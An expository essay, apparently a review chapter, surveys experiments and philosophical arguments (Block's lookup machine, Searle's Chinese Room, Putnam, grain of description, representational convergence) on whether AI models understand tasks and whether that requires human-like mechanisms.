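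In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a new task) to predict the force on each planet. If it already represented masses and distances, it should need only a few examples to learn this.

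The model predicted the forces badly, even for planets in our own solar system. The researchers then gave it thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a simple formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same data every time.

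They also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the results were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems. The models also weren't told that the numbers were forces, so they had to guess what the numbers meant as well as calculate the missing ones.

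In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to how Vafa's team represented positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and the tokens' embeddings started out random, so those for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the embeddings gave a rough idea of where a planet was but still scrambled the fine detail, and a model can't work out the force without an accurate distance.

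Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Vafa's team had found that ordinary numbers worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the model predicted from its own earlier outputs, and that adding random noise to the training inputs largely solved the problem. The new models then predicted orbits better than ones that used tokens.

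What the models represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable (about 0.999) and the ellipse less so. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, since over a short time step Δt

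next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Fitting an ellipse takes more points.

The models with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's, at least on data like this. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in situations unlike its training data. Their evidence comes only from probes, so the models may not use the force to make their predictions.

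Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They labelled boards 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned models on 100 examples and compared their answers for other boards. The models were more likely to give two boards the same answer if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to draw the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The models seemed to recover just enough of the board for the task they had learned.

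This is compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of Nanda's probes, because probing and fine-tuning measure different things. The probes show that the model contains the information, and the edits show that the model uses it to choose moves. Fine-tuning on a few examples shows which information a model uses most readily for a new task. The board was still of some use in fine-tuning. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which player had more discs on the board, one that had already learned Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

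### The same picture from two networks

Two networks can also agree on every possible input and still differ in how well they adapt to change. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing each point's colour from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and the software made random changes to the networks behind them. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures.

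The networks produce almost identical images but respond differently when someone changes a weight. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth while the rest of the face stays intact. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes distort the picture in ways that don't correspond to its parts. The researchers call this kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing affects others that should be independent.

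They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could make them worse at generalising and learning new things. The skull networks are not enough evidence to tell, because each draws only one picture. A language model learns from far more varied data, which might push it towards a more orderly structure. The tangled network also draws its training picture without mistakes, so the difference matters only to someone who wants to alter that picture.

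### Failing to generalise and differing from people

Researchers can show that a mechanism generalises badly without knowing how people do the task. They compared the taxi models with the streets of Manhattan and the orbit models with the law of gravity. They would need evidence about people to show that a mechanism is unlike a person's, and none of these experiments collected it.

A mechanism can be unlike ours and still generalise. Othello-GPT keeps no fixed record of which pieces are black and which are white, and it works out the board from the whole list of moves at once. Its moves are still almost always legal, even on boards that legal play could not produce. Small networks that add by rotation also generalise. Methods that people use can fail in new situations. Kepler fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions, but this method can't predict where the planet will go if something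 pushes it off its path. Similarly, a person who has only ever taken the quickest route across a city might get lost when a road on that route is closed.

The two criticisms are harder to separate when people decide what counts as the right generalisation. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Several rules may fit the examples. For example, if the grids are written as text, with a digit for each colour, a rule about the largest digit could give the right answer to a puzzle that its designers meant to be about position.

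In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, including o3, to solve grid puzzles and state the rule they used. With text input, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did and more often relied on superficial patterns, so accuracy overstated how well the models grasped the puzzles. With images, accuracy fell sharply, but it understated the models' grasp because they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it.

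A rule about digits is faulty by any standard because it will fail if someone recodes the colours. But another unintended rule could work on every version of a puzzle that anyone thinks to try, and the only objection to it would be that people would have chosen a different one. The rules the models state are also indirect evidence of how they solved the puzzles, and could be as wrong as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it does addition.

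## Whether understanding depends on what is inside a system

Researchers could fault the models of Manhattan and of planetary orbits because the models failed when the task changed. Philosophers have long argued about a harder case, a system that responds sensibly whatever anyone asks it. Some say such a system would understand, no matter how it worked. Others say understanding also requires a certain kind of internal structure, which need not be human-like.

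### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many people took the test to suggest defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that fits this definition but, he argued, has no intelligence.

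Block's machine stores every hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two people always replies sensibly. A large team of programmers has written the list in advance. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge responds, the machine searches again using all three sentences so far and types the fourth. It can reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all it does is search a list.

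If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is good at chess. But Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, without programmers, because of how it processes information. He suggests that intelligent processing may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. He can't say exactly what it requires, but for his argument he needs only one clear case of processing that isn't intelligent.

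Block's argument doesn't require machines to work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do, although psychologists find that their minds work very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. A particular kind of processing can still rule out intelligence, even if many other kinds allow it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. A simpler reply is that no one could ever build the machine.

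### The size of the table

Suppose a table had to cover every text of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each position multiplies the number of texts by 50,000, so the number of entries is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. With one entry per atom, the table could cover texts of only 17 tokens, or about a dozen words.

Most of those texts are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones are too numerous to store. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark instead of every sensible one. But if the judge types half the sentences, the machine still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

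No physical system can pass a broad test by lookup alone. A system that passes has to use the same parts for many different inputs, which is more internal structure than a lookup table has. Anyone who thinks understanding requires such structure can accept passing a broad enough test as evidence of understanding.

Block denies that this saves the definition. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it, even if physics forbids the machine. (He adds that physics might allow it, if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and can store any amount of information.)

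The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition should require a system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this gives up the original position, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. Also, if a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because our own methods may only postpone it long enough to be useful. But if postponing it is enough, some version of the lookup machine might qualify too.

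The size of the table better supports treating the test as evidence. Shieber (2006) argues that the Turing test can detect the extra conditions its critics demand, provided they accept statistical rather than logical proof and make weak assumptions about what can physically exist. He develops the idea in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, one party convinces another by answering questions that a cheat would almost certainly get wrong. A table that fits in the universe would lack nearly all possible conversations, so a judge who chose questions unpredictably would soon reach a missing one.

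A test can rule out a lookup table only if its questions are unpredictable. A table with 1,000 entries could answer a benchmark of 1,000 published questions, and language models do memorise some of their training text word for word. Ruling out a complete table also leaves many other poor mechanisms possible. Block suggests combining a limited set of stored conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's remarks into questions. Such a machine might do as well as most people, because they get bored and stop listening in long conversations.

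### The Chinese Room

Block's argument doesn't rule out that a better program might be intelligent. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) claimed that no program is enough for understanding, whatever its structure. His main example was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that the man hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so.

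Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

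A common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that a subsystem inside him understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle finds this implausible because the subsystem would have only rules about which shapes follow which, whereas an English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

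Each side assumes something it needs to prove. Searle argues that because the man carrying out the process doesn't understand, the process doesn't either, but a person can carry out a process without sharing its properties. For example, someone who worked through a chess program by hand could produce strong moves without knowing how to play. As Searle points out, the only reason the systems reply gives for thinking that the system understands is that it runs a program that produces the right answers. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

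If Searle is right, nothing researchers discover about a model's features and circuits could show that it understands, because a person could follow the same steps by hand. Understanding would require a machine with causal powers equal to those of a brain. *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises this view as the claim that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. Block, by contrast, thinks some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, depending on how their internal states affect one another.

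### What counts as understanding

Chen, Grimm and colleagues argue in *Machine understanding* (2026) that many of these disputes continue because people don't say which system, which subject and which kind of understanding they mean. The systems reply to the Chinese room argument, for instance, changes the system in question from the man to the whole room. Chen and colleagues set out two main accounts of understanding, and two further requirements that either could include, but don't defend one account.

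On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or algorithms, while on an ability-based account it means being able to do the right things, such as saying what would happen if circumstances were different.

A requirement about history is that a system's representations or abilities must also have come from suitable contact with the subject. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and its internal state would fit a second person called Alex just as well. People may hesitate to say that it understands the second Alex, because it has never dealt with her. A requirement about experience is that a system must also have certain feelings to understand certain things, such as love or grief.

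Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a limited set of observations. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 on Earth. For two seconds, it gives 19.6 metres. EQUATION ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for the times that LOOK-UP has stored. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. Which of them understands falling objects better depends on the account:

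| Account or requirement | What matters | Which program understands better |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Representations and algorithms | EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time |
| Ability-based, going by this test | The test score | LOOK-UP |
| Ability-based, including new cases | Success with times that aren't in the table | EQUATION, because LOOK-UP has no answer for them |
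| Requirement about history | Contact with real falling objects | Unclear, because the example doesn't say where EQUATION came from |
| Requirement about experience | Feelings or consciousness | No clear verdict |

If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to falling objects on Earth, including the effects of air. But that might support only the narrow claim that LOOK-UP understands something about those objects, not that it understands gravity.

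### What is only evidence

Chen and colleagues mainly stress the difference between understanding itself and evidence for it. On a model-based account, understanding lies in the program's internal structure, so a score of 83% is only indirect evidence of it. On an ability-based account, performance can constitute understanding, but the relevant ability covers more than the questions on any one test. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, someone still has to decide whether it understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized ones in a vacuum.

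The same distinction removes much of the conflict over Block's machine. If Block is right about the machine, sensible replies don't constitute intelligence, but they can still be strong evidence of it, because no system that could actually exist would produce them by looking them up in a complete table.

Test results that show understanding in people may not show it in machines. A law student's high score on the bar exam is good evidence of legal understanding because it plausibly reflects relevant knowledge and experience. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% without having practised law, and it might lack the general ability that the exam measures in people. Scores are also weaker evidence when developers train a system to do well on that particular test.

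Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a more pragmatic view. People can't observe one another's understanding, but they attribute it because this helps them predict behaviour without knowing the underlying biology. Van Dijk and colleagues ask when it would be reasonable to do the same with a language model. On this view, a model's internal structure can still matter indirectly. For example, someone who thought the orbit model had grasped gravity would wrongly expect it to predict forces.

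### Concepts, facts and principles

If understanding depends on internal structure, a theory of understanding has to specify which structure. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and match each to something researchers can look for in a language model.

Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet qualifies partly because it responds most strongly only to that bridge; otherwise it might represent bridges or landmarks in general. Another feature, found in later research, responds to eyes in written descriptions and in faces made of punctuation marks, and to code that draws eyes.

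To understand the state of the world, a model has to connect concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and this requires links between features. In the simplest case, a large weight in an MLP connects a neuron for the bridge to a neuron for San Francisco, so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. In practice, features rarely match single neurons, and the MLP's weights map the direction that represents the bridge to a direction that represents its location. Some facts change while the model is running, and the model then has to update its representation of them, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

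Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. It requires a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of inputs, including new ones. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that first memorised sums and then learned to add by rotation. They don't count the circuit that continues repeated sequences as principled understanding because, although it works for any tokens, it connects tokens rather than facts. By these standards, EQUATION contains a principle, while LOOK-UP contains unconnected facts.

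A circuit of this kind stays fixed once training ends, so Beckmann and Queloz call the understanding it provides crystallised. They contrast this with fluid understanding, which is needed to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. They think language models are weaker at the fluid kind, but that the models still have the understanding they gained in training.

A single model can contain all three kinds of structure alongside plain memorisation. Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who measured how much changing a model's weights increased its average error over many inputs. Changing weights that the model uses for only a few inputs has almost no effect on this average. Removing the weights with little effect suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory but largely preserved logical reasoning. So only part of the model worked somewhat like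 Block's table.

### Structure that a system never uses

A model-based account has trouble with internal structure that a system doesn't use. Chen and colleagues point out that if researchers found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who regularly misapplied it, people might be reluctant to say that this person understands the law. In a similar example from Beckmann and Queloz, a classifier could detect jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, yet no one would say that the climate model understands jet streams. For the same reason, detecting a concept in a language model with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model understands it.

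Psychologists also have trouble telling which internal processes human understanding depends on. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* reviews the theory that people understand sentences by simulating what they describe. People recognise a picture of a horizontal nail faster after reading that someone hammered a nail into the wall than after reading that someone hammered one into the floor. They seem to imagine the nail's position, but this could be a by-product of understanding the sentence rather than part of how they understand it.

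Interfering with the brain gives better evidence. In a 2005 study that Trott describes, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls the arms. People then recognised words for arm actions faster than words for leg actions. Pulses to the leg area had the opposite effect. Trott thinks there is good evidence that simulation happens, but less consistent evidence that people need it to understand language.

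Defenders of model-based accounts can add a similar condition for machines, that a structure counts only if it helps cause the system's behaviour and explain why that behaviour succeeds. Researchers have edited the bridge feature and Othello-GPT's internal board and shown that both help cause behaviour.

Other findings haven't yet met this condition. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions that represent Othello squares, neighbouring squares lay close together and formed a rough copy of the board's grid. But they didn't test whether the model uses this arrangement. Li and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this pattern with probes trained on random transformations of the moves, so some of it might come from the probing method.

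Researchers looking for a principle in a model need to find a change that alters many answers in the right way. Finding a part that causes the answers isn't enough, because LOOK-UP's entries cause its answers as directly as the formula causes EQUATION's. Changing g to 1.6, its value on the Moon, makes EQUATION right about every fall there, including 3.2 metres after two seconds, whereas changing one entry in LOOK-UP corrects only one answer.

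A causal condition also brings the two main accounts closer, because internal structure then counts only through what the system does with it. Chen and colleagues use the term "hybrid" for accounts that combine structure and ability, and they leave open whether the two main accounts might converge in practice.

Models may also use a structure without always following it. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on language models that contain a circuit for the logical form of arguments, along with other mechanisms that respond to content and can outweigh it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. Editing the circuit on a few prompts can show that a model is able to use logical form. Researchers have to test many arguments whose content suggests the opposite answer to learn how often the form decides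 the result.

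## Arguments for and against requiring human-like mechanisms

A system may need some internal structure to understand a task without needing the structure that people have. The stronger claim is that a system doesn't understand a task, or lacks competence at it, if its mechanism differs from the human one at some stated level of detail, however well it performs. Block's lookup machine doesn't support this claim, since Block also thought that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent.

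A weaker claim is that an unfamiliar mechanism is a reason to expect failures in new cases. Researchers can test this by trying new cases. The stronger claim would apply even to a system that never failed, but several arguments for it support only the weaker one.

### Competence as a human architecture

The stronger claim is true by definition if competence means having a particular human architecture. Linguists in the generative tradition, which Chomsky founded, study the internal knowledge that lets people produce and judge sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an English speaker matches "are" to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun, "cabinet". Generative linguists explain this by saying that the speaker groups words into phrases within phrases. A program that picked "are" from statistics about word sequences would give the right answer without the knowledge these linguists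 want to explain. Millière and Rathkopf report that many of these linguists conclude that language models lack real competence in syntax, even though the models write grammatical sentences and often judge sentences as people do.

Millière and Rathkopf object that this definition rules out competence in language models from the start, so no experiment on them could count as evidence either way. There is also growing evidence that models represent the nested structure of sentences, although they seem to compute it differently from how linguistic theories say people do.

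Another problem is that the architecture is a theory about people, and it could be wrong. If it were wrong, people would not be competent in their own languages by this definition. The definition is useful to a linguist explaining how people speak, but it can't establish whether another system can do the same task.

### People as the yardstick

Another argument for requiring human-like mechanisms draws on our experience with people. People are the only undisputed example of thinking that works through language, and language models learn from text that people wrote. We also know a good deal about how human abilities extend to new cases. For example, a student who can solve ten varied long division problems can usually solve an eleventh. We have no such experience with unfamiliar mechanisms, so a model's similarity to people may be the best reason to expect it to succeed in new cases.

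Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin by comparing models with people. They treat human abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", which guide what researchers look for first but are not conditions that every system must meet. Researchers can revise their categories as they learn more about a model's mechanisms, and might end up with categories that fit machines better than people.

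Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the attitude that any substantial difference from the human strategy is evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even when the model performs as well as people or better. Suppose a model has learned a general algorithm for addition that differs somewhat from the one people use. They argue that this difference gives no reason to deny that the model can add, and the model might even add better than people do.

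Their example assumes that the model's algorithm is general, which is hard to establish in practice. Researchers have shown this for the small network that adds by rotation, within the network's range, but not for most of what language models do. A mechanism's similarity to human ones is therefore useful evidence when little else is known about it, but matters less once researchers can predict what a system will do from the mechanism itself.

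### Failures that people can foresee

There is also a practical case for human-like systems, because people know roughly how other people go wrong. They get tired, skip steps and confuse similar names, and organisations guard against this with checklists and second opinions. These precautions may not work for a system like GPT-4, which counted 30 letters much more reliably than 29.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a test that gave BERT, an early language model, a short argument and two statements, of which it had to choose the one that fitted the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The options were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it isn't. BERT's accuracy was close to that of people. But words such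 as "not" in the options helped to predict the right answer, and when researchers changed the dataset to remove such clues, BERT did little better than guessing. This drop would have surprised anyone who assumed that BERT followed the arguments the way people do.

This is a good reason to be careful with a system whose mechanism is unknown, but similarity to people is only one basis for predicting errors. For the small network that adds by averaging, a formula predicts which pairs of numbers will cause errors, more precisely than anyone can predict a person's arithmetic mistakes.

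Human-like errors can also be undesirable. People tend to reject valid arguments when the conclusion is hard to believe, and some language models do the same. This shared bias makes the models easier to predict but no better at logic.

### Concepts and causal models

Mitchell and Krakauer also think human understanding is based on concepts, which are people's internal models of things, situations, events and themselves. These models include knowledge of what causes what, and they are compact and need little data. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is the progress in astronomy from Ptolemy's circles moving on other circles to Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravity. Such models let people work out what would happen if something changed, test their ideas by acting on the world, and explain them to others.

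Lake, Ullman and colleagues made a similar case in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They pointed out that people can learn a new handwritten character from a single example, while the neural networks of the time usually needed many. If understanding means having the kind of causal models that people can build from so few examples, a system that relies on a vast number of correlations doesn't understand, even when its answers are right.

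However, this requirement is for a certain kind of structure, which a system could have without being much like a person. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and upper abdominal pain. They asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, and the model's first choice was visual disturbances.

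When the researchers traced how the model reached this answer, they found that the symptoms in the prompt activated a feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that this feature activated others for further symptoms of the disease. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the other candidate diagnosis. This evidence comes from only one prompt, but there the model's answer depended on a representation of the disease and its effects, rather than only on words that often occur together in medical texts. Such a representation is the kind of structure that Mitchell and Krakauer describe, whether or not doctors' brains do anything similar.

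The point about data is also weaker than it seems, because it concerns how a system acquires a mechanism. Two systems could learn identical mechanisms, one from ten examples and the other from ten million, and it would be strange to say that only the first understands the task. Slow learning is better evidence about how a system will cope with unfamiliar tasks than about whether it understands a task it has already learned.

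Mitchell and Krakauer themselves don't insist on human-like mechanisms. They suggest that language models might have a new, nonhuman form of understanding, suited to problems with huge amounts of recorded knowledge. Human understanding would have the advantage where data are scarce and causes are clear.

### One ability in many forms

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a mental state such as pain can't be identical to a particular state of the brain. If it were, an octopus could feel pain only if its different nervous system could be in the same physical state as ours. Putnam thought it more likely that pain is whatever state plays a certain role, such as following an injury and making the animal pull away. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that the same mental state can exist in different physical forms.

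Putnam's argument counts against requiring a system to be made of neurons, but it is weaker against requiring a human-like algorithm. He identified mental states by how they lead to one another and to behaviour. A computer that followed the human method of addition step by step would have the same organisation as a person in this sense, but a network that adds by rotation would not, at least when described in detail. Anyone using Putnam's argument to defend the network would have to add that only a coarse role matters, such as producing the right sum for any two numbers.

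Variation among people is more direct evidence against requiring a particular mechanism. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different structures perform the same function, and Queloz and Beckmann note that separate brain pathways can support the same ability. People's methods also vary. Children Siegler studied switched between counting and remembering when they added. If understanding addition required one particular mechanism, such a child might understand one sum and not the next, despite getting both right.

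A comparison with people can also be unfair if it exaggerates how well people perform. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar tests, where researchers might demand almost perfect accuracy from a neural network while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. If other circuits sometimes interfere with a model's knowledge of grammar, some of its errors may also be slips.

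People also overestimate how well they understand everyday things. Queloz and Beckmann cite Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who found that people who felt sure they understood a familiar mechanism discovered large gaps when they had to explain it. A description of "the human mechanism" may therefore fit only experts at their best.

### The problem of grain

The stronger claim depends on choosing a level of detail, and it is hard to find one that works. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised this problem in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), as an objection to Putnam's argument. They argued that philosophers had described mental states coarsely enough for people and octopuses to share them, but brain states too finely to be shared. The contrast is much less striking when both are described in equal detail. Neuroscientists, for instance, regularly treat areas in different people's brains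 as the same area, although no two brains are identical.

Anyone who requires a human-like mechanism has to make a similar choice. Suppose the standard is an adult who works out 36 + 59 on paper:

| Description of the mechanism | Matches the adult | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right total | Any system that adds correctly, including a stored table | Only systems that get sums wrong |
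| Uses memorised sums of single digits | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The network that adds by rotation |
| Adds column by column and carries | A cash register | The same adult when rounding 59 to 60 |
| Uses the same brain cells in the same order | No one else | Every other person |

Whether a system meets a requirement to add as an adult does depends on how finely the adult's method is described. Any system that adds correctly meets it under the coarsest description, but only that adult does under the finest. An intermediate standard, such as using the column method, would imply that a cash register always understands addition, while the adult understands it when working on paper but not when rounding.

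Marr's algorithmic level doesn't solve the problem, because people can describe an algorithm in more or less detail. For example, they disagree over whether rotation and averaging are one algorithm or two.

Another approach would count a model as human-like if it differed from a person no more than people differ from each other. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied a test of this kind to 47 vision models, using brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 short videos. They first measured how well a model's activations predicted activity in each region of a person's visual system, and how well another person's brain activity predicted it. On this measure, the best models matched or beat the other brains in almost every region, and models with very different designs and training got similar scores.

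The researchers then tried a stricter test. Each brain region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern was very stable from person to person. Even the top models often failed to reproduce it. The same model can therefore seem as human-like as another person on one measure but not on another. Researchers can use differences between people to judge how close a match should be, but they still have to decide what to compare.

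*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a shared space of representations across different people's brains, which supports the idea that people are alike at some level. This finding helps define what a human-like representation of a picture would be, but it doesn't explain why a system would need one to understand the picture.

A third option is to choose the coarsest description that still predicts where a system will succeed and fail. This is less arbitrary because the task determines how much detail matters. For example, when numbers are represented on a single circle, rotation and averaging count as different mechanisms because averaging fails on some pairs of numbers and rotation doesn't. Storing the numbers in neurons rather than on a chip doesn't count as a different mechanism, because it doesn't change which pairs fail.

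But this level doesn't support the stronger claim. If two mechanisms differ at this level, one succeeds in cases where the other fails, and the better one might not be the human one. In that case, requiring a model to match people would mean requiring it to make their mistakes. Millière and Rathkopf also say that the right level depends on what researchers want to explain, which for a question about competence is success across a range of cases.

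### Whether models and brains converge

Whether human-like mechanisms are necessary would matter less if every capable system developed them anyway. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed something similar for representations, arguing that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on the same statistical model of the world. One reason they gave is that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them.

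They measured this by comparing neighbours. For each picture in a set, they found the k other pictures that a model represented most similarly, and then counted how many of these a second model also chose:

similarity = average of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks represented images in more similar ways. Researchers also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the matching captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

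Later work has narrowed this finding. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Some measures rise when a model uses more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items so that they no longer corresponded, repeating the whole comparison, and counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

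After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. Models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours, but not on how close they were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then compared which pairs of items were linked. More capable models generally had more links in common, but this trend faded as the researchers required the links' lengths to match more closely.

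The evidence about brains is also mixed. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared more than 600 models with recordings of brain activity and found that better models were more brain-like, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, similarity to the brain also rose before performance did. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested this by training models to become less brain-like. These models did worse on language tasks than similar models that kept their likeness to the brain. This suggests that the likeness is useful, although the training might have removed information about language that any good system would need, human-like or not.

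Other researchers doubt that the similarity means much. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), language-model representations failed stricter tests designed to rule out simpler explanations for their ability to predict brain activity. Linsley, Feng and Serre found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that vision models' similarity to primates had stopped rising, and in some cases was falling, as their accuracy reached or passed human levels. They suggest that the models may be using different visual strategies from primates.

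*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that as vision models and their training data grew, the models' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their similarity to brain activity levelled off. If this is right, a system's behaviour can become steadily more human-like without its internal activity becoming much more so.

Even if a model's representations fully converged with the brain's, the two might still use different mechanisms. Tosato and colleagues suggest comparing the effects of disturbing a model and a brain. Similar effects would be better evidence of a shared algorithm than similar activity.

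### Parallel mechanisms and trust

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Memorised text, crude shortcuts and general circuits can all contribute to the same answer, with little central control over which one determines it.

In one experiment, researchers searched GPT-2, an early language model, for a small circuit that could do a task on its own. They repeated the search 20 times, discouraging the reuse of connections they had already found, and found several circuits with little overlap. A model like this has no single mechanism for the task to compare with the human one.

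This matters for trust because people's abilities usually go together. Someone who can explain how to do a task can often also do it and spot mistakes in it. In a language model, each of these abilities may depend on different circuits. When researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, about the ABAB rhyme scheme, it correctly explained that the first and third lines must rhyme. It then completed a poem in which "out" and "soft" were supposed to rhyme, and when asked, correctly said that they don't.

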